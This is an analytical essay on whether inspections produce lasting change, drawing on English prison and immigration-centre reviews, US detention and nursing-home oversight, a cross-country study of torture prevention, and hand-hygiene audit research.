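HM Inspectorate of Prisons published 19 of these reviews in 2025–26, covering 17 prisons and two immigration removal centres. For the seven prisons that also had a full inspection report published that year, the gap between inspection and review ranged from seven and a half months at Onley to just under a year at Parc. Prisons had less time than that to act on the published report, which took about three months to appear. Onley and Ranby each had only five months between publication and the return visit, although their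 leaders would have had some idea of the findings earlier.

The 2025–26 annual report gives no total for the grades from the 19 reviews. In its first full year of reviews, the Inspectorate found good or satisfactory progress on roughly half the recommendations it followed up. The worst results were on purposeful activity, where 12 of 15 recommendations had insufficient or no meaningful progress.

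Individual reviews in the past two years have had quite different results. At Harmondsworth immigration removal centre, inspectors found good progress on 11 of 14 concerns. At Pentonville, HM Inspectorate of Prisons (2026) found good progress on three of the six concerns it followed up, reasonable progress on two and insufficient progress on one. At Featherstone, HM Inspectorate of Prisons (2026) found good progress on four of the ten it followed up. The Chief Inspector added that Featherstone's infrastructure would not improve without significant investment from the prison service, which a governor cannot supply.

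How successful Pentonville looks depends on whether reasonable progress counts as success. The prison made at least reasonable progress on five of its six concerns, but good progress on only three, and only a rating of good progress required clear evidence that things had improved for prisoners.

Inspectors can verify some changes even when the date of a visit is known in advance. Harmondsworth had doubled its staff and refurbished much of the building, changes that no manager could fake in the week before inspectors arrived. Records help too if they cover the months between visits. Reviewers can also discover that an institution acted late. At Pentonville in January 2020, HM Inspectorate of Prisons found that managers had done little about a very poor report until a few days before the review, though the report had been public for about five months.

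That last finding is usually read as a failure, but it also suggests that the date of the return visit prompted managers to act when the report had not. This fits the models of announced inspection, so a review may see a prison at its best in practices that staff can drop the following week, such as answering cell bells promptly.

Reviewers also look mainly at what is on their list. In 2019–20 the Inspectorate said its reviews were less about outcomes than about the effort management had put in. Harmondsworth received 11 good grades despite a serious gap in protection for people at risk of suicide. Health care staff there must report to the Home Office when a detained person may be suicidal. In the six months before the review they made eight such reports, although 28 people had been under constant watch because they were at imminent risk of harming themselves.

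A review also cannot show that the inspection caused the progress. The Inspectorate chooses places where it had serious concerns, so some would have improved by chance alone, and others got extra money or a new governor at about the same time. It is easier to test whether the grades predict lasting change. At the next unannounced inspection, inspectors could record how many of the findings graded "good progress" had become repeat findings. If few had, an announced review would be a good and inexpensive guide to lasting change.

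### Recommendations after deaths in custody

The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman handles complaints, investigates deaths in custody and makes recommendations to prevent further deaths. Its *Annual Report 2025 to 2026* (2026) counted 84 self-inflicted deaths among the cases the Ombudsman took on that year, and put the rate in prisons at about one every five days. The highest numbers were in reception prisons, which take people straight from court.

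Inspectors check whether prisons act on these recommendations. In 2017–18 they found that a third of the prisons they inspected had not implemented them properly, and in 2019–20 that about 40% of prisons had responded inadequately. In 2025–26, HM Inspectorate of Prisons found poor oversight of how the recommendations were implemented in half of the prisons that had had a suicide since their last inspection.

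The figures of a third, 40% and a half measure different things, so they can't be read as a steady decline. The last covers only prisons that had had a suicide, and it measures whether managers kept track of the recommendations. A prison with poor oversight could still have carried out most of them, while one with excellent records could have listed actions that night staff never took. The three figures do show that the problem has lasted for most of a decade, through three very different years for the prison system.

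In 2017–18 inspectors often found basic failures, such as staff not answering cell bells properly or not having been trained to respond to an emergency. About a quarter of the men who answered that year's survey said staff normally answered their bell within five minutes. At Liverpool, a night officer did not know he was carrying keys that could open a cell in an emergency. A governor can accept a recommendation about emergency access in good faith while officers on duty still do not know how to get into a cell.

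Delay is another weakness. According to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *PPO 2025 to 2026 Annual Report Data* (2026), the office issued 495 final reports on deaths in 2025–26, up 19% on the previous year, and 72% were on time. But of the reports for which it had received an inquest conclusion, it published only 48% on its website on time, down from 69% the year before. Other prisons with the same faults may therefore have to wait to learn from a death.

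Suicides are too rare for a single prison to judge from them whether it has done enough. One suicide every five days is about 73 a year. Spread evenly over roughly 118 prisons, that is 0.6 per prison, so a prison of average risk would have no suicides in more than half of all years by chance. A governor could easily ignore every recommendation and have no suicides for a year or two, or carry them all out and still have one. For a single prison, checking whether staff have changed what they do at night is a better guide than counting suicides the following year.

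## Case histories of places inspected again and again

Inspectors can check in one visit whether a prison has done what they asked, but they have to return to see whether the change lasted. Pentonville, a Victorian prison in north London that takes men straight from court, has been reinspected more often than most. It had full inspections in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2025, and shorter follow-up reviews in 2020, 2023 and 2026. Its four scores totalled 5 out of 16 in 2015, 8 in 2017 and 5 again in 2025.

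### Pentonville from 2022 to 2025

In July 2022 inspectors raised 15 concerns. Seven men had killed themselves since the previous full inspection. More than half the prisoners surveyed said that staff had victimised them in some way, and fewer than half of new arrivals had felt safe on their first night. The prison was badly overcrowded, and most men spent little time out of their cells.

Inspectors returned in April 2023 on dates the prison knew in advance. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an independent review of progress at HMP Pentonville* (2023) covers nine of the concerns. Inspectors found reasonable progress on five, insufficient progress on three and no meaningful progress on one, overcrowding. Ofsted, the education inspectorate, checked two more and found reasonable progress on both, so none of the eleven received the top grade.

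Some improvements were substantial. Managers had redesigned the booths where staff interview new arrivals, opened a unit for neurodivergent prisoners and told staff to check each new prisoner four times on the first night. Over the previous six months Pentonville had recorded the lowest rate of self-harm of any reception prison, and nobody had killed himself since the inspection. But managers could not show that staff had made all the first-night checks, and new cabinets for the first-night cells arrived while the inspectors were there. Charlie Taylor, the Chief Inspector, called the progress fragile and said there had been more "false dawns" at Pentonville than at most prisons.

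The next full inspection, in July 2025, was unannounced. This table follows seven of the 2022 concerns through three later visits. Inspectors reworded their list of concerns in 2025, so the last column gives the grade for the closest match.

| Concern in July 2022 | Review, April 2023 | Inspection, July 2025 | Review, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on the first night | Reasonable progress | Not addressed | Good progress |
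| Support for prisoners at risk of suicide | Reasonable progress | Not addressed | Reasonable progress |
| Feeling unsafe, victimisation by staff | Reasonable progress | Not addressed | Reasonable progress |
| Time out of cell | Insufficient progress | Not addressed | Insufficient progress |
| Overcrowding | No meaningful progress | Not addressed | Not followed up |
| Shortage of nurses | Reasonable progress | Addressed | Not followed up |
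| Waits for mental health care | Reasonable progress | Addressed | Not followed up |

In 2023 inspectors judged that Pentonville had made "reasonable progress" on seven concerns, including two assessed by Ofsted, but by 2025 the prison had addressed only two of the seven. Prisoners' survey answers had also barely changed. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an unannounced inspection of HMP Pentonville* (2025), 46% of prisoners had felt safe on their first night and 50% said staff had bullied or victimised them. A few new arrivals had no pillow in 2023, and by 2025 inspectors found first-night cells without bedding or cutlery, and one without a mattress.

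The 2023 grades may have been too generous. Inspectors had relied partly on the prison's own survey, in which fewer men reported feeling unsafe than in the Inspectorate's 2022 survey. Prisoners may answer more cautiously when prison staff are asking. But some of the progress was probably real and then lost. Three men killed themselves in the first half of 2025, after a period with no suicides, and recorded violence was almost a third higher than in 2022.

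The governor had left in December 2023, and the prison had gone through four heads of safety in two years. It held 1,189 men, 31% more than the certified capacity of the cells in use. The governor's departure does not fully explain the decline, because by 2025 he was the director responsible for London's prisons and still had authority over Pentonville.

The two improvements that lasted were both in health care, which outside providers run with their own staff. The providers had recruited 14 nurses and other health workers by April 2023 and cut the wait for a routine mental health assessment from ten weeks to two. They answered to the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, which had formally notified the service that it was breaching a regulation. The Inspectorate has no such power over the prison. The gains may have lasted because of the recruitment, because of the regulator, or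 because nurses depend less than teachers do on officers being free to unlock prisoners.

### The Urgent Notification and what followed

The July 2025 inspection led to an Urgent Notification, a procedure that dates from November 2017. An earlier bill would have made the government more accountable for how it answered inspectors' recommendations, but those provisions were lost at the general election. The Inspectorate and the government instead agreed the procedure without legislation (HM Inspectorate of Prisons, *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons welcomes new urgent notification agreement*, 2017).

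The Chief Inspector must write to the Secretary of State for Justice within seven days of the end of an inspection. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Urgent Notifications and IRPs* lists the factors he considers first: the prison's scores, how vulnerable its prisoners are, whether it has repeatedly done badly, whether it has failed to deal with earlier concerns, and how confident he is that it can change. The letter therefore depends partly on a judgement about the future, and two prisons with the same scores could be treated differently.

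According to the Ministry of Justice's *The Urgent Notification process*, most of the 28 days before the public reply are spent on diagnosis. A senior board appoints someone to lead the response and sets priorities, and a working group drafts the detailed actions. The prison then comes under what the ministry calls enhanced oversight, and the Inspectorate returns for a review eight to 12 months after the inspection.

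A notification embarrasses the minister and the governor but does not fine or close the prison. It also brings the prison extra staff and the attention of senior officials, while a slightly better prison may get neither. Few governors would seek a notification to get this help, but the procedure clearly works less like a penalty than like a way to get resources ahead of other prisons.

In *Urgent Notification*, Taylor (2025) blamed Pentonville's problems on failures that were mostly within the control of prison service leaders, despite the overcrowding and old buildings. Staff had illegally held men past their release dates because they miscalculated sentences. Inspectors had found one officer asleep and another missing when they should have been watching prisoners at imminent risk of suicide. Taylor also wrote that most staff wanted to do a good job, but that many had become disillusioned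 about improvement after years of poor performance. If he was right, repeated bad reports that lead to little change may make the next attempt to improve harder, because staff have seen earlier attempts fail.

The government replied in 22 days. In *Urgent Notification*, Mahmood (2025) promised as Secretary of State to monitor the prison closely. The Ministry of Justice's *HMP Pentonville Urgent Notification Action Plan* included two extra "safety floorwalkers", experienced staff who would coach officers on the wings, and open and covert checks on how quickly officers answered cell bells. The covert checks were, in effect, unannounced inspections by the prison itself. They could give night staff a continuing reason to respond, which an outside inspector who comes every few years cannot.

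By March 2026 Pentonville had made good progress on leadership, the first days in custody and sentence calculation. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an independent review of progress at HMP Pentonville* (2026) describes private interview rooms and refurbished showers in reception. Every new arrival now went to the induction wing, and the prison service's figures showed less violence against staff than a year earlier. But men still waited up to six hours in reception, and about a third of prisoners had no activity and spent more than 22 hours a day locked up. Many staff did not know what the Ombudsman had found after earlier deaths.

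Inspectors credited much of the progress to extra staff, including a senior manager appointed to lead the response, the two floorwalkers and more managers in the unit that calculates sentences. The floorwalkers' posts were for one year, so anything they achieved will become a residual effect only if officers carry on in the same way without them. The inspectors' opinion also seems to have mattered more to managers than that of the Independent Monitoring Board, whose volunteers visit all year round. According to the review, managers worked well with the inspectors but engaged only intermittently with the board.

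Three of the concerns in the table went from reasonable progress to not addressed and back to reasonable or good. The 2026 grades are better than those of 2023, when no concern got the top grade, and the extra staff are a plausible reason. But the 2023 review also found real improvements about as long after the inspection. The next unannounced inspection will be the first chance to see whether the latest improvements have lasted longer.

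### Woodhill and Swaleside

Woodhill, a high-security training prison in Milton Keynes, had its first Urgent Notification in 2023 and its second in March 2026. Inspectors had given it the lowest score for safety at every inspection since 2018. The sum of its four inspection scores fell from 11 in 2015 to 6 in 2023 and 5 in 2026. Taylor (2026) wrote in *Urgent Notification* that the prison had worsened despite "substantial support" after the first notification.

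HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an unannounced inspection of HMP Woodhill* (2026) found that the rate of violence between prisoners had risen by 23% since 2023, and the rate of assaults on staff by about 38%. In random tests over the previous year, 41% of prisoners tested positive for drugs, and managers thought the true figure could be nearer 55% because so many men refused the test. Recorded self-harm had fallen, but it was still among the highest of any men's prison.

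After its very bad inspection in 2023, Woodhill should have looked better the next time through regression to the mean alone. It did worse, which suggests that its problems were deep and lasting. It might have declined further without the extra support, but there is no way to know by how much.

The support paid for advice and extra managers, which would have done little about several of the prison's other problems. Inspectors found that the prison service had not provided enough money for refurbishment, and prisoners were still waiting for a long-delayed shower programme. Staff often cancelled classes because there were too few officers to supervise them, and the shortage also delayed urgent trips to hospital.

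The prison showed some signs of recovery under a governor who had arrived six months before the inspection. Malicious fire alarms had fallen from more than 900 to about 300, and the number of cell fires had halved. If the new governor brought about these improvements, they came roughly two years after the first notification, so the notification cannot explain much of their timing. He might also leave before the improvements are secure. HM Inspectorate of Prisons found that only a dozen governors were still running the same prison as in 2020.

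The government published its second plan for Woodhill on 16 April 2026, 28 days after the notification became public. It included window grilles and wiring to stop drones delivering drugs. The Justice Gap reported that the Howard League, a penal reform charity, doubted whether special measures work at all if a prison can need them twice in three years. That is a fair question about Woodhill, but a prison with two notifications is the most likely to make the system look useless. Prisons that improved after one and never needed another would not attract the same comment.

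By 2025, Swaleside, a training prison in Kent, had fully addressed none of the concerns inspectors raised in 2023. It may have made partial progress, but prisoners would have noticed little of it. Three-quarters of those surveyed said they had felt unsafe there. During 2025, six men were assaulted on their first night, one of them by 14 prisoners.

Woodhill and Swaleside belong to a group of prisons for men serving long sentences. In 2025–26 the Inspectorate reported that activity and safety were getting worse across the group, and it also criticised Wakefield, Whitemoor and Lowdham Grange. Drones were bringing in larger packages of drugs, and the prisons had broken cameras, missing netting and windows that were easy to breach. Some of the decline at Woodhill therefore probably had a cause that no local plan could have fixed, even a well-funded one. An inspectorate that judges each prison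 separately can miss this kind of cause, although Taylor did note in his Woodhill letter that this was his third notification in 18 months for a prison in the group.

### Wormwood Scrubs and Harmondsworth

Wormwood Scrubs, in west London, recovered from a position much like Woodhill's. By 2017–18 it had received the lowest score for safety three times running. In 2021 inspectors rated its safety reasonably good, two grades higher. In 2025 they lowered the rating to not sufficiently good, which was still one grade above the lowest. The 2021 gain is hard to interpret because that inspection took place during the pandemic, when prisons kept men in their cells for much longer than usual and there were fewer opportunities to fight.

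HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an independent review of progress at HMP Wormwood Scrubs* (2026) covers nine concerns from the 2025 inspection. Inspectors found good progress on two, reasonable progress on two, insufficient progress on two and no meaningful progress on three. The best result was on drugs, where the share of random tests that were positive fell from around 35% at the inspection to 20% in the six months to January 2026. Staff were searching people more thoroughly at the gate, had resumed testing prisoners they suspected of using drugs, and had improved a wing for men who wanted to stay drug-free.

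Inspectors noted that other London prisons had not seen a similar fall. Those prisons are a rough comparison group because they face much the same drug market and pressures on staff, so a citywide cause is unlikely. But the comparison does not show that the inspection caused the fall. Managers may already have been planning a campaign against drugs, and a prison with an unusually high rate is likely to see some fall anyway.

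The prison had made hardly any progress on other concerns. About 40% of prisoners were locked up during the working day, the same share as at the inspection. Managers still kept men from different wings apart, which stopped many of them getting to work, classes and family visits. Fewer than 1% of prisoners had a key worker, an officer who meets them regularly, and managers had no plans to change this. A new cell-bell system that would let managers monitor response times was at least eight years from completion.

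Money explains the cell bells, but the rest was at least partly the managers' choice. They had concentrated on safety, and that was where they made progress. This is what one would expect if inspection gives managers a list to choose from. Inspection could still do a lot of good, particularly if managers choose well, but the unpopular or disruptive items would return as repeat findings.

The visit also had a small but very visible presence effect. Inspectors found a storeroom that rats had infested for several weeks. After they raised the problem, staff cleared the room, redecorated it and blocked the holes. The work required no new budget or governor, so it is fair to ask why staff hadn't done it before the inspection.

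Harmondsworth, the immigration removal centre near Heathrow, had a better review than Pentonville or Wormwood Scrubs, and the Inspectorate's annual report called it "well-led" and "much-improved". Its staff had doubled, which could alone have produced several of its 11 good grades, because more officers can mean more time out of rooms, quicker answers to requests and less tension. Extra officers would not have improved its poor reporting of people at risk of suicide, which was a job for health care staff.

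### Immigration detention in the United States

The English histories mostly concern one inspectorate that cannot punish anyone. American immigration detention had several inspecting bodies, and the government could penalise the companies and local authorities that ran the facilities. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency responsible for detention, hired a private company, the Nakamoto Group, to inspect facilities every year or two. ICE's Office of Detention Oversight carried out more thorough inspections, and ICE stationed monitors at some sites. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who is independent of ICE, also sent teams to make unannounced inspections.

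In 2018 the inspector general concluded that ICE's inspections and monitoring of detention facilities did not lead to sustained compliance or systemic improvement. The private inspectors had too much to cover and were not consistently thorough, so they missed problems. The Office of Detention Oversight was good at finding problems but inspected too rarely to make sure facilities fixed them. ICE did not follow up properly, and some deficiencies went uncorrected for years.

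Adding inspectors doesn't help much if their findings don't lead to penalties. In the deterrence condition, more visits raise *p*, the chance of detection, but the penalty *F* is close to zero for a facility that knows nothing will happen when it is caught. The inspector general found in 2019 that ICE rarely used the financial penalties in its contracts, even though its inspectors had recorded thousands of failures. ICE also granted waivers exempting facilities from some standards. A contractor could reasonably have concluded that correcting a fault was optional.

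ICE also made poor use of its inspection results. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ICE was not analysing them comprehensively to identify trends. Without thorough analysis, an agency will struggle to tell an isolated lapse from a problem that recurs across many facilities, and so may never look for a common cause.

### Nursing homes that pass and fail in turn

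State inspectors check US nursing homes on behalf of the federal government, which can fine them, stop payments for new residents or exclude them from the public programmes that fund much of the care they provide. A home that fails an inspection must correct its faults, and inspectors usually return to confirm that it has.

The GAO reported in 1999 that many nursing homes with serious faults corrected them in time to escape the penalty and then failed again. In 2007 it reviewed homes with a history of harming residents and found that many were still moving in and out of compliance, although the government had toughened enforcement since the earlier report. Fines were often at the low end of what the law allowed. Officials seldom excluded a home because its residents would have had to move.

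Suppose, using invented numbers, that a home saves $1,000 a week by employing too few nurses. Inspectors come once a year and always notice, but the home avoids any penalty if it is fully staffed within four weeks and stays so until the follow-up visit. If it cuts the staff again after each follow-up, it complies for four weeks a year and keeps $48,000. Making the fine ten times larger would change nothing, because the home never pays it. A penalty for the original failure that applied even after the home corrected it would change its behaviour, as would a heavier penalty for failing the same standard twice.

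Pentonville also had a good review followed by a bad inspection, but probably for a different reason. A governor saves nothing personally by leaving new prisoners without bedding. More likely, attention moved elsewhere, key managers left and the number of prisoners rose.

### What separated the places that improved

Staffing is the most obvious difference. Harmondsworth doubled its staff, and Pentonville's health care teams filled their vacancies and kept most of their recruits, while Woodhill was still short of officers. But Pentonville's gains in 2026 came from a handful of experienced people in well-chosen posts, so how an institution uses extra staff may matter as much as how many it gets.

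Inspectors could do little about physical faults without money for buildings. Overcrowding at Pentonville, the showers at Woodhill and the cell bells at Wormwood Scrubs all remained unresolved because national officials made the decisions. Taylor repeatedly ended his reports by asking for sustained support from the prison service, which suggests he had come to see the governor as only one of the people his inspections needed to influence.

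The effect of changing leaders is harder to judge. Woodhill showed its first signs of stability after a new governor arrived. Pentonville got worse under a new governor and then improved, apparently under the same man with a stronger team below him. Good leaders probably matter a great deal, but it's easy to judge a leader as good just because scores rose.

The availability of sanctions did not clearly separate the places that made progress from those that relapsed. Harmondsworth and Wormwood Scrubs made progress even though the Inspectorate could not impose sanctions, while the American institutions relapsed under a system that had them. Since ICE seldom used its penalties and nursing homes could often escape theirs, these cases provide little evidence of what a prompt and unavoidable penalty would do.

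A handful of chosen cases cannot prove which factor mattered. These places are on record because they were bad enough for inspectors to keep returning, so the cases leave out institutions that improved after one visit. Several things also changed at once at each place. Harmondsworth, for example, got more staff and a refurbishment at the same time, and the inspectors who had asked for the changes also judged whether it had improved.

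## Comparisons of torture prevention across countries

Comparing whole countries allows a wider comparison than studying a handful of often-inspected prisons, because some countries have gone for years without any outside monitors. In their 2016 study, Carver and Handley led more than 20 researchers who tracked 16 countries from 1985 to 2014 to find which preventive measures were associated with less torture. The Association for the Prevention of Torture, a campaign group in Geneva, funded the study and summarized its results in *Yes, Torture Prevention Works* (2016). Carver explains in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* that he and Handley accepted the money only on a guarantee that the group would have no say over methods or conclusions.

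### How the study scored torture and its prevention

Official figures on torture are unreliable because torturers work in secret and governments tend to start keeping records of torture at about the time they decide to stop it. Earlier researchers had mostly scored countries from the wording of annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. One of those scales implausibly rated torture as much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia.

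Carver and Handley built their own torture score, which ran from 0 to 5, with 5 the worst. Researchers checked the annual reports against other documents and interviews, then rated each country for each year. Frequency counted for 0 to 3 points, from no torture to routine torture. A country got one more point if torture happened throughout its territory and another if the methods were especially severe.

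The researchers also coded more than 60 preventive measures in four groups. Detention safeguards protect people just after arrest, for example by giving them a lawyer. Prosecution covers the investigation and punishment of torturers. Monitoring covers visits by outsiders, including ombudsmen, judges, members of parliament, campaign groups and international committees. Complaints bodies hear individual grievances but are not courts. The researchers scored each measure 0, 1 or 2, once for the law and once for practice. A country whose law required a medical examination in custody, but whose police always sat in on it, would get 2 for the law and 0 for practice.

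Sixteen countries over 30 years gave 480 "country-years" to compare. These provide far less information than 480 separate countries would, because a country's police behave much the same from one year to the next.

### Which measures went with less torture

*Factor interaction in prevention of torture* (Petersen, 2018) gives the detailed statistical results. Petersen is a doctor and former vice-chair of the United Nations subcommittee that visits places of detention. The table covers only the practice scores, because the scores for laws were weakly linked to torture in every group.

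| Group of measures, in practice | Link with less torture, taken alone | After allowing for democracy, conflict, wealth and population |
|---|---|---|
| Detention safeguards | Strongest by far | Significant in nearly every model |
| Prosecution of torturers | Second | Not consistently significant |
| Monitoring | Third | Not consistently significant |
| Complaints bodies | Weak | Not consistently significant |

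The safeguards that mattered most were simple. Police held people only in official places, told their families promptly, and let them see a lawyer and an independent doctor. In *Detention safeguards*, Carver credits the near-disappearance of torture from the United Kingdom's criminal justice system to a 1984 act that brought free lawyers to police stations and required officers to record interviews. Turkey adopted similar safeguards from 1999, while it hoped to join the European Union, and torture fell sharply. It rose again in the last four years of the study, when the police neglected many of the safeguards.

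The evidence that monitoring reduces torture is weaker than its supporters suggest. The Association for the Prevention of Torture attributes a direct effect to monitoring bodies, and Carver calls them apparently important in both prisons and police stations. But the link between monitoring and less torture was not consistently significant once the analysis controlled for conditions in each country, so the claim that monitoring helped depends heavily on the simple comparisons and the histories of individual countries. International visits were moderately associated with less torture, about as strongly as national monitoring was.

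The feature of monitoring that best predicted less torture was that nobody threatened or punished the monitors, followed by interviews with detainees. Petersen objected that an absence of threats cannot itself reduce torture and is better seen as a condition for monitors to do their work. It may also indicate a government that tolerates scrutiny, which might torture less even without visits.

Carver and Handley detected no preventive effect from complaints bodies. Carver adds that these bodies may still help complainants, though the bodies' findings don't seem to deter the authorities. Bodies that could compel evidence and passed cases to prosecutors were somewhat more strongly associated with less torture. Some systems punish complainants, which would weaken any effect. In Hungary, for example, prosecutors could charge someone with slander for an "unfounded" allegation against a named officer.

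### How monitors could work through detention practice

A monitoring body can recommend that police call a detainee's family within the hour. If the police agree and torture then falls, the improvement appears in the detention score, and the comparison may attribute none of it to monitoring.

This affects the statistics directly. Suppose that each extra point on the monitoring score raises detention practice by *a* points, and each extra point of detention practice changes the torture score by *b*. If monitoring also changes torture directly by *c*, then

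total effect of monitoring = *c* + *a* × *b*

In an invented example where *a* is 0.5, *b* is −0.4 and *c* is zero, an extra point of monitoring lowers the torture score by 0.2. A regression estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. If it included detention practice as well as monitoring, it would estimate zero effect for monitoring, because monitoring lowers the score only by changing detention practice.

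Monitoring scores had risen by far the most over the 30 years, while torture declined, and Petersen suspected that monitoring had improved detention practice. In their reply, Carver and Handley accepted that it could, but maintained that the safeguards had the primary effect and that a government could introduce them without any monitoring body, as the United Kingdom had done.

Both positions can be right because they concern different questions. A campaigner choosing which reform to demand needs to know that safeguards matter most, while a government deciding whether to pay for monitors needs to know the total effect of monitoring, including any safeguards that would not exist without it. The study cannot provide an estimate of that total effect because the researchers did not assess whether monitors' recommendations changed law or practice.

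### Objections to the study

The study contains very little evidence on national preventive mechanisms, the visiting bodies that the Optional Protocol requires. Only the United Kingdom and Georgia had a working one at any point in the period, and both had given the job to existing institutions. Georgia's began work in 2009, so it accounts for six of the 480 country-years. The Association for the Prevention of Torture acknowledges that the study did not set out to evaluate these bodies. The association's database on the protocol, *Base de datos OPCAT*, now lists 96 member states and 79 designated mechanisms.

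Carver and Handley also left out ill-treatment that falls short of torture. Monitors spend much of their time on overcrowding, dirty cells and poor health care, so the study tested only part of their work. An inspectorate in a country with little torture could greatly improve its prisons without changing the country's score.

Petersen also worried about this exclusion because police who come under scrutiny may switch to methods that leave no marks, which their government can then describe as mere ill-treatment. He feared that this explained some of Turkey's apparent success. Carver and Handley replied that they had applied the United Nations definition of torture, not governments' definitions, and had not treated torture as milder because it left no marks. Their reply resolves the problem of labels but not fully that of detection, since researchers are less likely to hear of abuse that nobody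 can document.

The scoring has some odd results. A few cases of severe torture spread across a whole country score 3 (one point each for frequency, spread and severity), and so does routine but less severe torture in half of it. Carver and Handley defended the severity point, arguing that prevention sometimes made methods less severe before it made torture rarer. They added that a finer scale would have made different researchers' ratings less consistent.

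Petersen also thought pooling the countries had hidden the best result. In parts of Georgia in the mid-2000s, monitors visited police stations every week and torture by police fell sharply. He compared the pooling to mixing a cup of boiling water with 15 cups at 20 degrees. Nobody measuring the mixture, at 25 degrees, would guess that one cup had been boiling.

Carver and Handley answered that poor monitoring had received lower scores, so Georgia's success had contributed to the overall finding. This is a good reply to the water example, in which the measurer knows nothing about the separate cups. But if weekly visits and merely regular visits both earned the top mark on the three-point scale, the analysis could not show that weekly visits work better. Georgia's success is also hard to attribute to weekly visits alone, because campaigners there were also promoting an anti-torture law and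 educating officials and the public.

Petersen mainly objected that Carver and Handley had ranked measures that work only in combination. A medical examination, for instance, deters nobody if judges ignore the doctor's report. Carver and Handley replied that their regression had examined how the measures interacted, and that every country chapter considered them together. They also argued that if every measure depends on all the others, reformers have a long list and no priorities. However, including several measures in one regression shows what each adds when the others stay the same. Learning whether monitoring works better where courts convict torturers requires testing the combination itself. Their reply describes no such test, and sixteen countries may be too few for one.

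### Evaluating Georgia's mechanism

Georgia's national preventive mechanism later asked for an evaluation to mark its tenth anniversary. For the evaluation, Carver and Handley (2020), in *Evaluating national preventive mechanisms*, developed a four-part model covering the mechanism's resources and independence, its work, whether the authorities adopt its recommendations, and whether torture falls. They scored Georgia's preventive measures with 63 questions, giving more weight to the measures most strongly linked to less torture in the 2016 study.

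| Georgia's score, as a share of the maximum | 2008 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Detention safeguards | 55.1% | 60.3% |
| Prosecution | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Complaints | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Monitoring | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Overall, weighted | 63.5% | 67.6% |

Carver and Handley reported that the torture score fell from a high of 5 to 2 over the same period. They reasoned that better detention practice or monitoring was the most likely cause, because the prosecution and complaints scores had not changed.

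That reasoning leaves out causes that the 63 questions do not cover, several of which the article describes. Torture by police had already fallen sharply before the mechanism existed. In the prisons, the mechanism reported torture for years, but the government ignored the reports. Then in 2012 a video of prisoners being tortured caused a national scandal, and a new government adopted many of the recommendations. Early releases and more lenient sentencing also halved the prison population. An overall gain of four percentage points in preventive measures seems too small to explain most of such a large fall in torture.

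The mechanism has a clearer link to a change in how long police keep video recordings. It recommended more cameras in police stations and longer storage of the recordings, and the authorities now keep footage for about a month instead of 24 hours. Carver and Handley attribute this directly to the recommendations. This change also illustrates the indirect route, because it raised the detention score. The rest of that score's rise came from better practice on medical examinations.

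The monitoring score was higher because police stopped threatening the institution's monitors, not because visits became more frequent or better. Police had made such threats before 2009, and in 2006 officers threatened to plant drugs on a monitor who had seen them beat a detainee. No such threats followed in the next ten years. The number of visits would have been a poor measure anyway. The recorded number fell steeply from 2014 because staff had previously counted even half-hour meetings with complainants as visits.

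Carver and Handley also warn against judging monitors by how many of their recommendations the authorities carry out. Georgia's monitoring body called for prisons to close when there was no money to replace them, and some eventually closed. A body that asked only for repairs would have had a higher share of its recommendations carried out, but it would have missed the torture.

The model is partly circular because its weights come from the 2016 correlations, and Georgia was one of the 16 countries used to calculate them. A high score therefore means that a country has the measures that were associated with less torture in that study, and the same doubts apply about whether those measures caused the decline.

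### What national scores cannot show about a visit

Researchers have done little since then to extend the comparison. Heintze (2025) introduced a project on which countries create these mechanisms and how their design affects detention, and noted that little research had addressed either question. With 79 mechanisms to compare, researchers could now test whether torture falls after a country sets one up, and whether it falls faster than in similar countries that have not yet done so.

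Even that test would have to account for governments' motives. Turkey wanted to join the European Union, and Chile was rebuilding its democracy. Governments with such aims tend to introduce several preventive measures at once, so monitoring may be correlated with less torture because both result from the same decision. Controlling for democracy and wealth does not remove this problem, since two equally rich democracies can differ in how much they want to stop torture.

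National scores also combine every police station in a country. If weekly visits ended beatings at one station but not at the others, the country's score might not change. In Kyrgyzstan, police evaded both the safeguards and a monitoring body by waiting to take people into official custody, so monitors could have visited every official cell and found nothing.

A yearly score also cannot separate the presence effect from the residual effect. Two countries could have the same monitoring score even if officers in one stopped beating detainees only for the two days of a visit and officers in the other stopped for good. Separating the two effects would require comparing inspected and uninspected days.

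## Comparisons of inspected and uninspected days

Researchers who compare inspected days with uninspected ones compare each institution with itself. Its managers, buildings and budget are the same on both, so they cannot explain a difference in behavior. Inspectors go to bad institutions more often, but this doesn't bias the comparison.

To compare inspected and uninspected days, researchers need a record kept by someone other than the inspector, since inspectors record nothing on the days they are away. The date of the visit must also be unrelated to how the institution is behaving that week. If inspectors come because of a death or a complaint, the inspected week will probably look worse than the weeks around it, whatever effect the inspectors have.

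Since 2016 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, has collected payroll data from nursing homes for every day of the year. In *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) used these data and found that staffing varied widely from day to day, was low at weekends, and often fell below the level the agency expects. A home that was well staffed when inspectors visited may therefore have been short of nurses later the same week.

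Swings like these don't by themselves show that homes respond to inspectors. If inspectors came mostly on weekdays, homes would have more staff on inspection days even if no manager reacted to the visit. A fair test compares an inspected Tuesday with the Tuesdays before and after it. The payroll record may also become less reliable. VUMC's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) reports that the agency has used payroll data in its public star ratings since April 2018. That gives homes a reason to look well staffed in the data even when no inspector is due.

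### Changes that end within minutes or a day

To check whether staff clean their hands, hospitals usually send an auditor to the ward to watch and count. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, tested how much the auditor changes what staff do. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour because they know someone is observing them.) An electronic system logged every use of hand rub and soap in two units of a Canadian teaching hospital for eight months. In the hallways, staff cleaned their hands about three times as often when an auditor was in sight as when none was.

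The rate rose only after the auditor arrived, so the auditors had not just happened to come at busy times. It also rose only where staff could see the auditor, which suggests that the audit did not make the whole unit more careful, even for an hour.

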